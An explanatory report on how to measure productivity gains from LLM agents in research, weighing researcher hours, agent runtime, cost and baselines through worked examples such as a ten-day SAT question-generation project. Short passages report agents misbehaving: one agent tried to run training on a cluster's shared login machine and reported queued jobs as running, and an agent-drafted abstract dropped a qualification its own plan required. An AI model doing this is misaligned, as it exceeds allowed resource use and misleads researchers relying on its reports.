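# Productivity gains from LLM agents in research once the researcher's own time is counted

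## What is compared when a project is called more efficient

Productivity is the ratio of what people produce to what they put into producing it. In research, the output may be a paper, a dataset or a tested hypothesis, and the main input is usually the working time of trained people. Researchers can now hand large parts of that work to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code runner or web search. Some of the reported gains are large. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), for example, compares ten days of work with agents with an estimated six months without them. The size of the gain in such a comparison depends on what is counted on each side.

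### What agents do and what people keep

A researcher who asks a chatbot for code has to copy it, run it, read any error message and ask again. An agent also runs the code and reads the errors, repeating the cycle until it reaches a result or a stopping point set by its instructions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent tool Codex, therefore measures delegated pieces of work rather than conversations.

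*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one such cycle in detail. The researchers asked a single agent to improve the design of an image-recognition network. In each round, the agent read its log of earlier experiments, proposed one change, edited the code and submitted a training run to a shared computing cluster. When the run finished, the agent compared the accuracy with that of the best design so far, kept the change if it helped and otherwise reversed it. The agent completed about a hundred rounds. The two researchers wrote the brief and the rules, and stepped in at a few points, for example to give the agent access to published papers or to move it on to a harder dataset.

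AI systems can now do part of nearly every stage of computer-based research, including searching the literature, cleaning data, writing and debugging code, running the analysis, and drafting the text. Scientists use them more for some stages than others. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with the company's models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, although researchers spend only an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that, among 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Sessions and messages measure use, and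 heavy use of a tool does not necessarily save much time.

Researchers who use agents mostly still choose the question and judge what the answer means. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an agent to reproduce a published particle-physics analysis and then extend it. The agent inspected the software, wrote and tested the simulation scripts, and traced an unexpected shift in the results to its cause. The physicists set the objective, authorised the production runs, judged whether the agent's proposed checks made physical sense, and took responsibility for the final claims. Liao and colleagues see a similar division among ChatGPT users. Scientists developing a specific research question typically bring the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of their requests, they also ask it to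 clarify, check or revise its output.

Researchers choose this division, and some leave almost all the work during a run to the agents. In the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human entered an access key, opened a terminal window and did nothing else until the agents had produced and revised a paper. Human time during these runs was close to zero, and whatever human time the project needed came before and after them.

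### Elapsed time, researcher hours, agent runtime and money

Reports of efficiency use four quantities and often switch between them. *Elapsed time* is calendar time from the start of a project to its end. *Researcher hours* are all the time people spend on the project, including directing, checking and repairing the agents' work. *Agent runtime* is the number of hours the agents run. *Money* covers salaries, charges for the models, and computing.

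Different measures of efficiency can give different results for the same project. Suppose that analysing a dataset takes a researcher 45 hours over 9 days without AI. With agents, the researcher works 15 hours over 3 days, while the agents run for 60 hours. The researcher's time costs $60 an hour, and the agents cost $300 in total.

| Quantity | Without AI | With agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
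| Elapsed time | 9 days | 3 days | 3x |
| Researcher hours | 45 | 15 | 3x |
| Agent runtime | none | 60 hours | no ratio |
| Money | $2,700 | $1,200 | 2.25x |

Elapsed time and researcher hours both fall to a third, but the two reductions match only because the researcher works five hours a day in both versions. If the agents needed supervision for ten hours a day, the project would still take 3 days, but the researcher would spend 30 hours on it and the gain in researcher hours would be 1.5x. The saving in money is smaller than the saving in hours because the agents cost money, and it would disappear if they cost $1,800.

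Runtime matters through the agents' bill and any delay it causes, both of which are already in the table. Dividing the 45 hours of human work by the 60 hours of runtime gives 0.75x, but this ratio doesn't show a loss because nobody had to work those 60 hours.

The same mismatch can also overstate the gains from agents. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) concerns an automated system for systematic reviews, which are exhaustive searches and summaries of the studies on a question. On average, reviews of four pathogens took the system 20.0 hours of logged processing, compared with an estimated 385.1 hours of work for human reviewers, a ratio of about 19 to 1. But the 20.0 hours are runtime, and the human work saved depends on how long people would spend setting up the system and checking its output. If that took 40 hours, the ratio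 of researcher hours would be just under 10 to 1.

Agent runtime can also exceed 24 hours in a day, because one person can run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that by mid-August of that year, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures only how long the agents ran. It counts eight hours spent on a dead end the same as eight hours spent solving the problem, so it does not show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

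Runtime can also be hard to measure. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one investigator's agents, reports 579.7 hours of active system time over 96 active days, labeled "Not human labor time". The total rises to 674.1 hours when the time cap used in the estimate is raised from 30 to 60 minutes.

Elapsed time may depend little on how fast an agent works. Safdar and Saadeldin's project lasted about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that was waiting for the cluster or training the networks, and only 10% was agent activity, so an infinitely fast agent would have shortened the project by about a week. Using agents can also add delays of its own. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before they had a draft, and usage limits stopped one run for a total of 6.3 hours.

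Unusually, Safdar and Saadeldin also report human time separately. Apart from their recorded interventions, they spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during the active phases. If every weekday of the ten weeks was active, that adds up to 50 to 100 hours, even though the agent made all the day-to-day decisions. The project also used about 2,400 hours of processor time on the cluster. They do not claim that the arrangement was cheaper than a human researcher.

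Money is worth measuring separately from time, because agents replace some salary costs with computing costs, and a laboratory can save researcher hours while spending more in total. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how researchers divide their time and, as a separate metric, what share of research spending goes on computing. Gao and colleagues likewise want future tests of agents to record human time, total elapsed time and computing cost side by side. They did not log active human time in their own project, so they give no figure for how much faster it went.

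### Speedup, and how to convert percentages

The *baseline* is how long the same work would have taken, or how much it would have cost, without AI. *Speedup* is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. A speedup of 2x means the work took half the time, 1x means no change, and anything below 1x means the work took longer. A speedup figure is ambiguous unless it is clear which time was measured, since a project may have one speedup in elapsed time and another in researcher hours.

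Experiments often report a percentage change in time instead. If AI changes the time by *p* percent, with *p* negative when the time falls, then

speedup = 1 / (1 + *p*/100).

Two results from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how a change in task time converts to a speedup. In both experiments, experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without, assigned at random. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A 100-minute task would therefore take 119 minutes, which is a speedup of 100/119, or 0.84x. In a later experiment, which began in August 2025, programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI. A 100-minute task would then take 82 minutes, which is a speedup of 100/82, or 1.22x. METR writes this result as a "speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown because the minus sign refers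 to the change in task time.

With the same conversion, the range of uncertainty is 0.72x to 0.98x for the early result and 0.92x to 1.61x for the later one. The later range includes 1x, or no effect. METR considers the later figure unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers who expected the most from AI refused to take part or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it.

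Surveys often report hours saved, which can be converted into an overall speedup only if total hours worked are known. The scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means doing work that would otherwise have taken about 47 hours, a speedup of roughly 1.2x across the whole week. The speedup on the tasks where AI helped could be far higher.

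Large speedups are also more sensitive to forgotten hours, because each hour is a larger share of the time that remains. This is harder to see in percentages, where cutting the time by 80% looks close to cutting it by 90%, although the first is a 5x speedup and the second is 10x. In the invented project, five uncounted researcher hours would lower the speedup from 3x to 2.25x. If the researcher had recorded only 5 hours, the reported speedup would be 9x, and the same five uncounted hours would cut it in half.

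### Three conditions of a fair comparison

A speedup is meaningful only if both versions of the project produce the same output at the same quality. A draft that still needs a week of correction is not equivalent to a finished paper. Even in METR's later experiment, where each programmer had described the task beforehand, some said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Agents can make the result better or worse. If they make it better, comparing hours alone understates the gain, and the comparison also has to consider how much more the work is worth.

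Both totals must also *cover the same tasks*. If the 45 hours in the invented project include 9 hours of writing up, and the 15 hours with agents stop at the finished analysis, the like-for-like speedup is 36/15, or 2.4x. The total with AI should include work that exists only because of the agents, such as writing their instructions or fixing their mistakes, even though the total without AI has no equivalent. People also choose different work once agents are available. Some of METR's programmers said they had moved towards tasks that suit AI, and it is hard to say that AI saved time on a task nobody would otherwise have done. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

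Finally, someone must have *measured the baseline or estimated it credibly*. Any error in the baseline changes the result: if the invented project would really have taken 30 hours without AI, the speedup is 2x instead of 3x. Measurement requires somebody to do comparable work without AI, which few projects have the resources for. If the baseline is estimated instead, the estimator should at least be told exactly what to imagine. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI development project of that name, drew on 769 task records from 56 participants, who estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI, with the scope, the quality requirements and all other resources held fixed. They could also rate a task infeasible without AI, in which case there is no baseline and so no meaningful speedup. By contrast, *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in the analysis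 of starlight, has only its authors' retrospective estimate of the time taken, without complete logs of time or cost, and does not present it as a measured saving.

A project with agents that appears to have gone several times faster raises two questions. The first is whether the gain remains once every researcher hour is counted and priced. The second is whether, if it does, other people working on other problems would see a similar gain.

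## A ten-day project set against a six-month estimate

In February 2026, An set out to learn whether language models can write mathematics questions as good as those in the SAT, a test that many American students take when they apply to college. The project took ten days instead of an estimated six months, and a single researcher directed the models and agents throughout. The quality of the questions matters to the comparison as much as the hours do.

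### What the models and the researcher did

The College Board, which runs the SAT, offers teachers an online question bank. The researcher downloaded its 1,682 mathematics questions, 1,071 of them multiple-choice, as PDF files, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro converted them into structured text. AI tools also found free textbooks from the publisher OpenStax, converted four of them into plain text and split the text into 2,980 passages, keeping each definition with the example that followed it.

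A program then looked for the passage that best fitted each question. It represented questions and passages as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and gave each pairing a score:

score = 0.3 × (similarity of the passage to the question's topic labels) + 0.7 × (similarity of the passage to the question's wording and explanation).

Two inexpensive models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each received the best passage and the original question's topic, skill, difficulty and kind of thinking, then wrote a new question to the same specification. GPT-5-nano produced 1,071 questions and Gemini about 1,065, for a total of 2,136. The same two models graded the original and new questions from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria drafted by an AI system, such as whether the marked answer was correct and whether the wrong answers were plausible. The grading prompts did not include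 each question's source.

Average grades were high and nearly equal. Gemini gave the originals 4.80 and the two new sets 4.82 and 4.89, while GPT-5-nano gave the originals 4.64 and the new sets 4.66 and 4.68. An also tested each criterion for equivalence. A criterion passed only if the 90% confidence interval for every difference between the three sets of questions fell within a fifth of a standard deviation of zero. Between 9 and 12 of the 24 criteria passed, depending on which model did the grading and whether the analysis paired each new question with its original. This was below the threshold of 19 for "practical similarity".

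Ten criteria failed in every version of the analysis, but the new questions were not necessarily worse on them. On five of the ten, including the plausibility of the wrong answers and the depth of the skill tested, both graders rated both new sets at least as highly as the originals. They rated the new sets lower on two others, how well a question matched its stated skill and whether it tested only that skill. Gemini marked down some of the originals for referring to graphs or tables that had been lost in the conversion to text, which put the originals at a disadvantage.

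Language models assigned all of these grades, so the grades do not show that teachers or students would find the questions equally good. An lists expert ratings and trials with students as next steps, so the 80 hours do not include them.

### The 80 hours and the 1,040 hours

The researcher worked about eight hours a day, weekends included, from 2 to 12 February. More than half of that time, 42 hours, went on pipeline engineering, which meant building, testing and repairing the scripts that moved data between steps. Some of this was overhead that a project without agents would not have. Designing the evaluation and analysing the results took 12 hours, obtaining and formatting the data took 10, and framing the research question took 8. The remaining 8 hours went on quality control and interpretation, which included validating scripts, spot-checking output and deciding whether to agree with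 the models' grades. Spending all 8 of those hours reading the new questions would have allowed only 13 seconds for each.

The model charges came to $62. Gemini cost $42, OpenAI's models $9, and converting the textbooks $11. This total excludes subscriptions to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which together cost $40 a month.

The six-month figure is a retrospective estimate, with the usual weaknesses of such estimates. It assumes a full-time doctoral student who already knows the field and writes the code without AI. The estimate has six parts, which total 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week.

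| Part of the estimate | Weeks | Hours | Counterpart in the ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search and finding datasets | 2 | 80 | Finding datasets |
| Extracting and cleaning the PDFs | 4 | 160 | Yes |
| Building the textbook collection and matching it to the questions | 4 | 160 | Yes |
| Generating and reviewing questions | 8 | 320 | Generation by models, spot checks by the researcher |
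| Designing the evaluation and scoring | 4 | 160 | Scoring by models |
| Statistical analysis and writing up | 4 | 160 | Analysis |
| **Total** | **26** | **1,040** | **80 hours** |

At face value, finishing in ten days instead of 26 weeks (182 days) is a speedup of about 18x in elapsed time. In hours worked, the speedup is 13x (80 hours instead of 1,040). The elapsed-time figure is higher only because the researcher worked at a rate of 56 hours a week, while the hypothetical student works 40.

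Few academics could keep up that pace for long. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 research-active professors in the United States. On average, they expected to work 48.55 hours a week but spend only 18.51 on research, with the rest going to teaching, administration and fundraising. At that rate, 80 hours of research would take a professor more than four weeks, and the speedup in elapsed time over a full-time student would be about 6x.

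### Hours recorded but not priced

The paper cautions that the comparison "excludes the researcher's own time cost", and that including it would make the advantage smaller. This caveat refers to the money value of the researcher's hours. An reports the 80 hours, and the 13x figure takes them into account, but neither side of the comparison includes a salary, so the only sum of money in it is the $62.

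The omission could badly mislead anyone comparing the $62 with the cost of employing a student. For example, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Stipend Levels* gives a minimum hourly wage of $21.39 in 2025–26 for graduate student workers with duties like those of a graduate assistant. At that wage, 1,040 hours cost about $22,250, or 359 times the model charges. But even at the student's wage, the 80 hours would cost about $1,710. Adding the model charges and a month of subscriptions brings the total to about $1,810, which lowers the ratio from 359 to 12.

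Converting the hours into wage costs changes the comparison little if everyone earns the same, because the wage applies to both sides and nearly cancels out. It matters much more when the person directing the agents is paid more than the person who would have done the work without them.

### Recalculating the gain

Each step in the recalculation below uses an illustrative assumption that a reader could reasonably reject. The purpose is to find out which assumptions the 13x figure depends on.

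The first adjustment is for tasks that appear in only one of the two figures. The six-month estimate includes a literature search and writing up, but the five categories of time recorded for the ten-day project mention neither. The paper's appendix on research activities only links to a coarse daily log, which doesn't settle whether that time was counted. At least some of the writing probably came after the ten days ended, because the reference list gives later access dates, 13 and 14 February, for three web sources.

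Suppose the 80 hours include no literature search or writing, and that writing accounts for two of the four weeks estimated for analysis and writing up. Removing those two weeks and the two for the literature search leaves 22 weeks, or 880 hours, and a speedup of 11x. This slightly understates the speedup, because the two weeks for the literature search also cover finding the datasets, which the 80 hours do include. An equally legitimate method is to keep the full estimate and add the missing work to the 80 hours. If the search and the writing took the researcher another 40 hours, the speedup would be 1,040/120, or 8.7x.

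The eight weeks for generating and reviewing questions are harder to justify. They are the largest part of the estimate and allow about 18 minutes for each of 1,071 questions, which a test-preparation company might well need if it worked without AI. But the study tests whether machine-written questions are as good as human ones, so a machine has to write them whoever does the study, and the College Board had already supplied the human questions. A student without agents would have written a script to send the passages to the models. If that script took no time, 14 weeks (560 hours) would remain and the speedup would be 7x. If it took a week, the speedup would be 7.5x.

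Human checking makes a bigger difference. If a person rates all 2,136 new questions and spends three minutes on each, which is fast for 24 criteria, the rating takes 107 hours, more than the whole project took. If the estimate's four weeks for evaluation and scoring already include human scoring, the 107 hours are added only to the total with agents, and the speedup is 560/187, or 3.0x. If the student would also have used models as graders, both totals grow by 107 hours, and the speedup is 667/187, or 3.6x.

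This step could reasonably be less strict. Keeping the eight weeks, on the grounds that they include reviewing the questions by hand, would give a speedup of 880/187, or 4.7x. Rating every question may also be unnecessary, and An proposes that experts rate a representative subset. Rating 200 questions at the same pace would take 10 hours and keep the speedup above 6x.

Finally, Drexel University lists An, who directed the agents, as an associate professor. If an academic's hour costs twice as much as a student's, 187 academic hours cost as much as 374 student hours. The student's version takes 667 hours, so the labour cost falls by a factor of 1.8.

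| Assumptions | Without agents | With agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, at 40 hours a week | 1,040 hours | 80 hours | 13x |
| Without literature search and two weeks of writing | 880 hours | 80 hours | 11x |
| Also without eight weeks of generation and review | 560 hours | 80 hours | 7x |
| Also with human rating, added to the side with agents | 560 hours | 187 hours | 3.0x |
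| The same, with human rating added to both sides | 667 hours | 187 hours | 3.6x |
| The same, with an academic's hour at twice a student's | cost of 667 student hours | cost of 374 student hours | 1.8x |

The agents still produce a 1.8x gain when several assumptions are unfavorable to them at once. That figure is not a better estimate of the true gain than the 13x, and other assumptions could move the estimate further in either direction. For example, the comparison applies only to a researcher who already has the necessary expertise, so it leaves out time spent learning to use the agents. Twenty hours of learning would lower the original 13x to 10.4x, although the researcher would not have to repeat those hours for the next project.

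### What an academic's hour costs

Published pay roughly supports the assumption that an academic costs twice as much as a student. The professors in the survey used by Bertolotti and colleagues had a mean salary of $159,028, or about $63 an hour over 52 weeks of 48.55 hours. The $21.39 minimum at UMBC corresponds to its master's-level stipend spread over 40 hours a fortnight. On the same basis, the doctoral stipend comes to about $28 an hour, so a professor's hour costs a little over twice a doctoral student's. Universities often pay doctoral students' tuition as well, which narrows the gap.

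The saving in labour cost is sensitive to this ratio. If the academic's hour cost three times as much as the student's, the saving would shrink from 1.8x to 1.2x, and at about 3.6 times it would disappear. If a student did the 107 hours of rating instead of the academic, the saving would rise to 2.5x. The estimate also leaves out the supervisor's time that the student's version of the project needs. Counting one hour of supervision a week would raise the saving from 1.8x to about 1.9x.

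Salary is only a rough measure of what an hour of the researcher's time is worth. The more relevant measure is *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use of that time. If the researcher would otherwise have spent the 80 hours on an equally promising study, the project displaced as much progress as an average professor makes on research in four weeks. If the hours would have gone to routine paperwork, the loss was much smaller. Some of the hours were on weekends, which cost the university nothing extra but took up the researcher's free time.

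One way to price the researcher's time is to ask what researchers would pay to have an hour back. In the survey, professors considered hypothetical offers from their university, such as dropping all administrative duties in return for a lower salary, and stated the lowest salary they would accept. From these answers, Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that the median professor would give up $68 for one less hour of administrative duties. Professors might choose differently if the offers were real, but the figure is close to the $63 they earn per hour. At $68 an hour, the 80 hours are worth $5,440, or about 88 times the model charges, so the researcher's time was almost the entire cost of this project.

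Opportunity cost also applies to the baseline. The 1,040 hours are a saving only if a student would otherwise have worked them. If no student was available, or if nobody would have spent six months on this question, the alternative to using agents was no study. The gain would then be the value of the finished study minus the value of the researcher's 80 hours.

### What finishing sooner is worth

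The strongest defence of the original comparison is that it concerns elapsed time. The paper claims that AI greatly shortens this for a skilled person, and so changes what is feasible "within a grant cycle, a semester, or a conference deadline". It explicitly rejects the interpretation that AI makes research cheaper.

The recalculation weakens this claim less than it would weaken a claim about cost. With 107 hours of human rating counted on both sides, the researcher would need 187 hours, or 23 days at the pace of the original project, and the student would need nearly 17 weeks. That is a 5x speedup in elapsed time, while the same assumptions reduce the saving in labour cost to 1.8x. Several people could also share the rating and finish it in a few days.

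How much the saved time is worth depends on whether anything is waiting for the result. If a conference deadline is four weeks away, finishing in 23 days rather than 17 weeks decides whether the project meets it. If the deadline is a year away, either is fast enough. Speed also matters in research on AI models because newer models may make the results less useful. The study tested models as they were in February 2026, and six months of work would have ended in August. The test-preparation industry was changing too. Google had announced free SAT practice tests in Gemini on 21 January, less than two weeks before the project began.

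In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US academics to trade the size of a hypothetical grant against its length. The average researcher would give up about $50,000 for one more year. The median grant at their institutions is $300,000 over three years, so that is a sixth of the money for a third more time.

If a year is worth $50,000, the 172 days between the ten-day project and the six-month estimate are worth about $24,000, several times the value of the researcher's 80 hours. This figure is generous, because the $50,000 buys an extra year for everything a grant pays for, not just one project, and because the six-month estimate may be too long. From the same answers, Myers and Tham found that researchers value a 1% larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one, which suggests that time is usually not the main constraint. Many grant holders would therefore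 care more about agents saving money than saving time.

Part of the benefit of speed is also taken from other researchers. In a separate experiment in the same survey, academics who imagined receiving a longer or larger grant were less inclined to speed up their work. Myers and Tham take this as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. Someone who finishes a study five months early may therefore win a grant that would have gone to another applicant. If all the applicants use agents, that advantage largely disappears, although the results still become available sooner.

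## The hours a researcher spends directing and checking agents

An sorted the 80 hours of the SAT project by stage, such as obtaining the data or designing the evaluation. Each stage mixes work any researcher would have had to do with work that existed only because of the agents, and the breakdown does not show which hours a second project would also need. Sorting the hours by purpose separates these kinds of work.

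### Six kinds of hours

Let *H* be the average number of researcher hours per project when a researcher uses agents. Then

*H* = *F*/*N* + *P* + *W* + *V* + *R* + *U*.

The set-up time *F* occurs once for all *N* projects, while the other terms recur in every project. The right-hand column below gives their values for an invented data analysis that would take 40 hours without AI.

| Term | How the researcher spends the time | Hours |
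|---|---|---|
| *F* | Setting up the agents and learning to use them | 30, once |
| *P* | Specifying the work: writing instructions, preparing files, answering the agent's questions | 3 |
| *W* | Waiting for an agent, when the time is useless for anything else | 1 |
| *V* | Checking the results | 6 |
| *R* | Repairing or redoing faulty work | 4 |
| *U* | Research that stays human, such as choosing the question and interpreting the answer | 10 |

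Everything except *U* is overhead. On the first project, the researcher spends 30 + 3 + 1 + 6 + 4 + 10 = 54 hours, a speedup of 40/54, or 0.74x, so the agents slow the work down. A second project of the same kind brings the total to 78 hours, against 80 without AI, so the agents have now saved slightly more time than the set-up took. Over ten projects, the set-up averages 3 hours per project, *H* falls to 27 and the average speedup is 1.48x. Each further project still takes 24 hours, so the average speedup can approach but never exceed 40/24, or 1.67x.

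A researcher on the same project could easily remember only the time spent writing the instructions and doing the research, count 13 hours, and report a much better speedup of 3.1x.

Some hours are hard to classify, especially those spent waiting. If the researcher reads papers for the project while an agent runs, that time belongs in *U*, but time spent answering unrelated email doesn't count toward the project. Only lost time counts as *W*, and short runs can waste more of it than long ones because five minutes is too little to start anything else. Running several agents at once reduces the waiting, but the researcher then has to remember what each one was doing, which adds to *P* and *V*. If colleagues review the agents' work, their hours count too.

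Spending more time on one term can also reduce the time needed for others. Suppose the researcher in the example spends two more hours writing automatic tests for the agent's code, and the tests save four hours of checking and repair. Although *P* increases, *H* without set-up falls from 24 to 22 hours, so the highest possible speedup rises from 1.67x to 1.82x.

### Deciding whether to delegate a task

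Researchers usually decide about one task at a time, such as cleaning a file or writing a simulation. Suppose the task would take *T* hours by hand, and that instructing the agent and checking its result takes *c* hours. The agent gets one attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the researcher throws the result away and does the task by hand. Delegating therefore takes *c* hours for certain and another *T* hours with probability 1 − *p*. It saves time on average if

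*c* + (1 − *p*)*T* < *T*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *c*/*T*.

Delegating a task to an agent saves time on average only if the agent's chance of success exceeds the hours needed to instruct and check it divided by the hours the researcher would need to do the task alone. For a five-hour task with one hour of instructing and checking, the threshold is 20%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would reduce the expected total to 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 hours. If instructing and checking took four hours, the threshold would be 80%, and using the same agent would take longer on average than doing the task alone.

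Delegation suits work that takes a long time to do but is quick to describe and check. Mathematics with proof-checking software is an extreme case, because the software does most of the checking.

A failed attempt may still be useful. If the researcher can always repair a bad result of the five-hour task in two hours, delegating takes at most three hours and saves time even if the agent never gets the task right unaided. But if the researcher spends two hours trying to save a failed attempt before starting again by hand, a failure adds seven hours instead of five, and the break-even success rate rises from 20% to 43%.

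Researchers often step in before an agent's attempt has failed. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own research staff use agents, covers tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful ones had involved at least one human intervention. The chance of success therefore depends partly on how many hours the researcher spends instructing the agent. An estimate that combined the success rate of supervised agents with the researcher hours needed for unsupervised ones would overstate the benefit of delegation.

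### Errors that pass the check

The rule *p* > *c*/*T* assumes that the researcher recognises every bad result. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the five-hour task, and that the one hour of instructing and checking catches three out of four failures. In 15% of cases, the researcher finds the error and redoes the work. In 5%, the researcher accepts a wrong result, which later costs *L* hours, for example because other analyses relied on it. The expected total is

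1 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05*L* = 1.75 + 0.05*L*.

This is less than five hours only if *L* is below 65. A wrong label on a figure might waste ten minutes, so delegating would be a good choice. A mistake in cleaning a dataset that several studies use could easily waste more than 65 hours. Under the simple rule, the researcher would delegate in both cases, because 80% is far above 20%.

Missed errors also inflate the recorded speedup. With a perfect check, the expected total would be 2 hours per task, a speedup of 2.5x. With the imperfect check, the researcher records an average of 1.75 hours until the errors come to light, a speedup of 2.9x. If checking takes half of the one hour spent directing and checking the agent, a researcher who skipped it would record 30 minutes per task, a speedup of 10x, but would accept a wrong result one time in five. Skipping the check would save time over the imperfect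 check only if each missed error later took up less than about 8 hours of the researcher's time.

The comparison should also include human mistakes. If the researcher's own work would contain an equally serious undetected error 5% of the time, the harm from missed errors is nearly the same either way, and delegating is worthwhile again, even for the important dataset. Only the *additional* errors that get through should count against the agent, and measuring them requires checking the human work just as carefully.

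### Three projects that recorded human involvement

Few projects log enough to fill in the formula. Three that come closer than most show the human hours turning up in different places.

Safdar and Saadeldin supervised their image-recognition agent for one to two hours a day during active phases, with good reason. The agent twice tried to start training on the cluster's shared login machine, sometimes ended its turn without reading a result, and mistook queued jobs for running ones. Safdar and Saadeldin fixed these problems by changing the instructions or adding small control scripts. They list nine interventions over the whole project, including several rewrites of the research brief. They give no hours for these or for designing the workflow, which grew out of earlier attempts that went badly, so *F* and *P* are missing from the total.

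If supervision took 50 to 100 hours in total, it averaged 30 minutes to an hour for each of the roughly one hundred experiments. Whether that saved any researcher hours depends on the experiment. In the first phase, 40 of the 42 experiments only changed settings in a configuration file. A person can do that in minutes, although choosing the setting and interpreting the result takes longer, so the saving may have been small or even negative. In the next phase, 16 of 21 experiments changed the code, which usually takes a person much longer. Safdar and Saadeldin give a single rate of supervision for all phases, so they don't show whether the harder experiments needed more.

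A few human decisions also mattered far more than the time they took would suggest. By the end of the first phase, the agent kept proposing plausible adjustments, few of which helped. The researchers then gave it access to published papers, allowed it to change the code and asked for new mechanisms. Accuracy on the first dataset rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because they changed several things at once, it isn't clear which one helped, but the agent had not changed its approach on its own. An efficiency calculation that counts all researcher hours equally would not capture the effect of these decisions.

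In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, the physician Anas Alzahrani describes 115 days of working with agents that kept their files and notes from one session to the next. The 579.7 hours of system activity do not measure Alzahrani's labour, but the 8,059 logged messages from the user's side, about 84 per active day, give some idea of it. If each message took one minute, including reading what came before it, the total would be 134 hours. At three minutes each, it would be 403 hours. The logs do not show which estimate is closer, and that difference alone changes any speedup calculated from these hours by a factor of three.

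Alzahrani's records also contain 482 outputs, such as manuscripts, teaching materials and software changes, and 889 events that involved a failure, a check, a correction or a new rule. That is 1.8 such events per output, which a log of outputs alone would have left out. The ratio is only a rough guide to overhead, since Alzahrani extracted both counts from the system's notes by keyword and did not systematically count abandoned work. Events could also range from a quick look at a citation to an afternoon of repairs.

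The human part of the work did not visibly shrink over the 115 days. As the system accumulated notes and reusable procedures, Alzahrani gave it a wider range of work, and the paper describes the result as "capacity expansion, not proven labor substitution". The extra work is a gain if it was worth doing, but it cannot be expressed as hours saved on a fixed task.

The five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* are at the other extreme, because nobody gave the agents any research advice after the start. The speedup is almost unlimited if we count only the researcher's hours during the runs.

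Much of the human work came before the five runs that counted, during 13 development runs with changes to the instructions between them. The instructions for the research and reviewing agents eventually reached about 13,000 words. If each development run had taken five hours of human time, *F* would be 65 hours, or 13 hours for each of the five papers. Agents also wrote the assessments after the development runs, so the true figure could be lower. If the same instructions go on to produce a hundred papers, those 65 hours would come to less than an hour per paper.

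Researchers would still have to spend time judging the papers. An AI reviewer reran every first draft and reproduced its numbers but raised 40 objections, and the main ones concerned interpretation. In one draft, scrambled data had produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the abstract left out the qualification that the agent's own plan required. The research agent accepted all 40 objections in full or in part. Other AI models then gave the final papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. A human evaluation is still planned.

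Until someone carries out that evaluation, *V* is missing from the human total. Suppose a specialist needs six hours to judge a paper and finds one in five worth using. Each useful paper then takes 30 hours of judging, even though the agents worked alone. *U* was also close to zero in these runs. In 19 of the 20 outside AI reviews, the reviewer thought the study's design made the paper's main answer partly predictable. An hour of human thought before the run might have produced a more informative question, which better checking afterwards cannot do.

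### How common the overhead is

Surveys and usage records cover many more people than these cases, though in less detail. Scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, but the survey also found "substantial time spent verifying AI outputs". The size of the gain depends on whether the scientists had already subtracted that time. If a scientist who works 40 hours a week reports saving 7 hours without subtracting 3 hours of checking, the true saving is 4 hours, and the speedup across the week falls from about 1.2x to 1.1x.

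The scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Producing a hypothesis in an hour instead of a day saves researcher time, but someone still has to test it, possibly in a laboratory. Counting hypotheses would therefore exaggerate how much research the scientists had completed. The saved hours were not necessarily wasted, though, because a longer list gives researchers more to choose from.

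The scientists studied by Liao and colleagues followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT. They did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, and was 34% for research software. These percentages are based on messages, so they leave out checks such as running the code or opening the cited paper. They also don't measure the time spent on each follow-up, which could be ten seconds or an hour, including thought.

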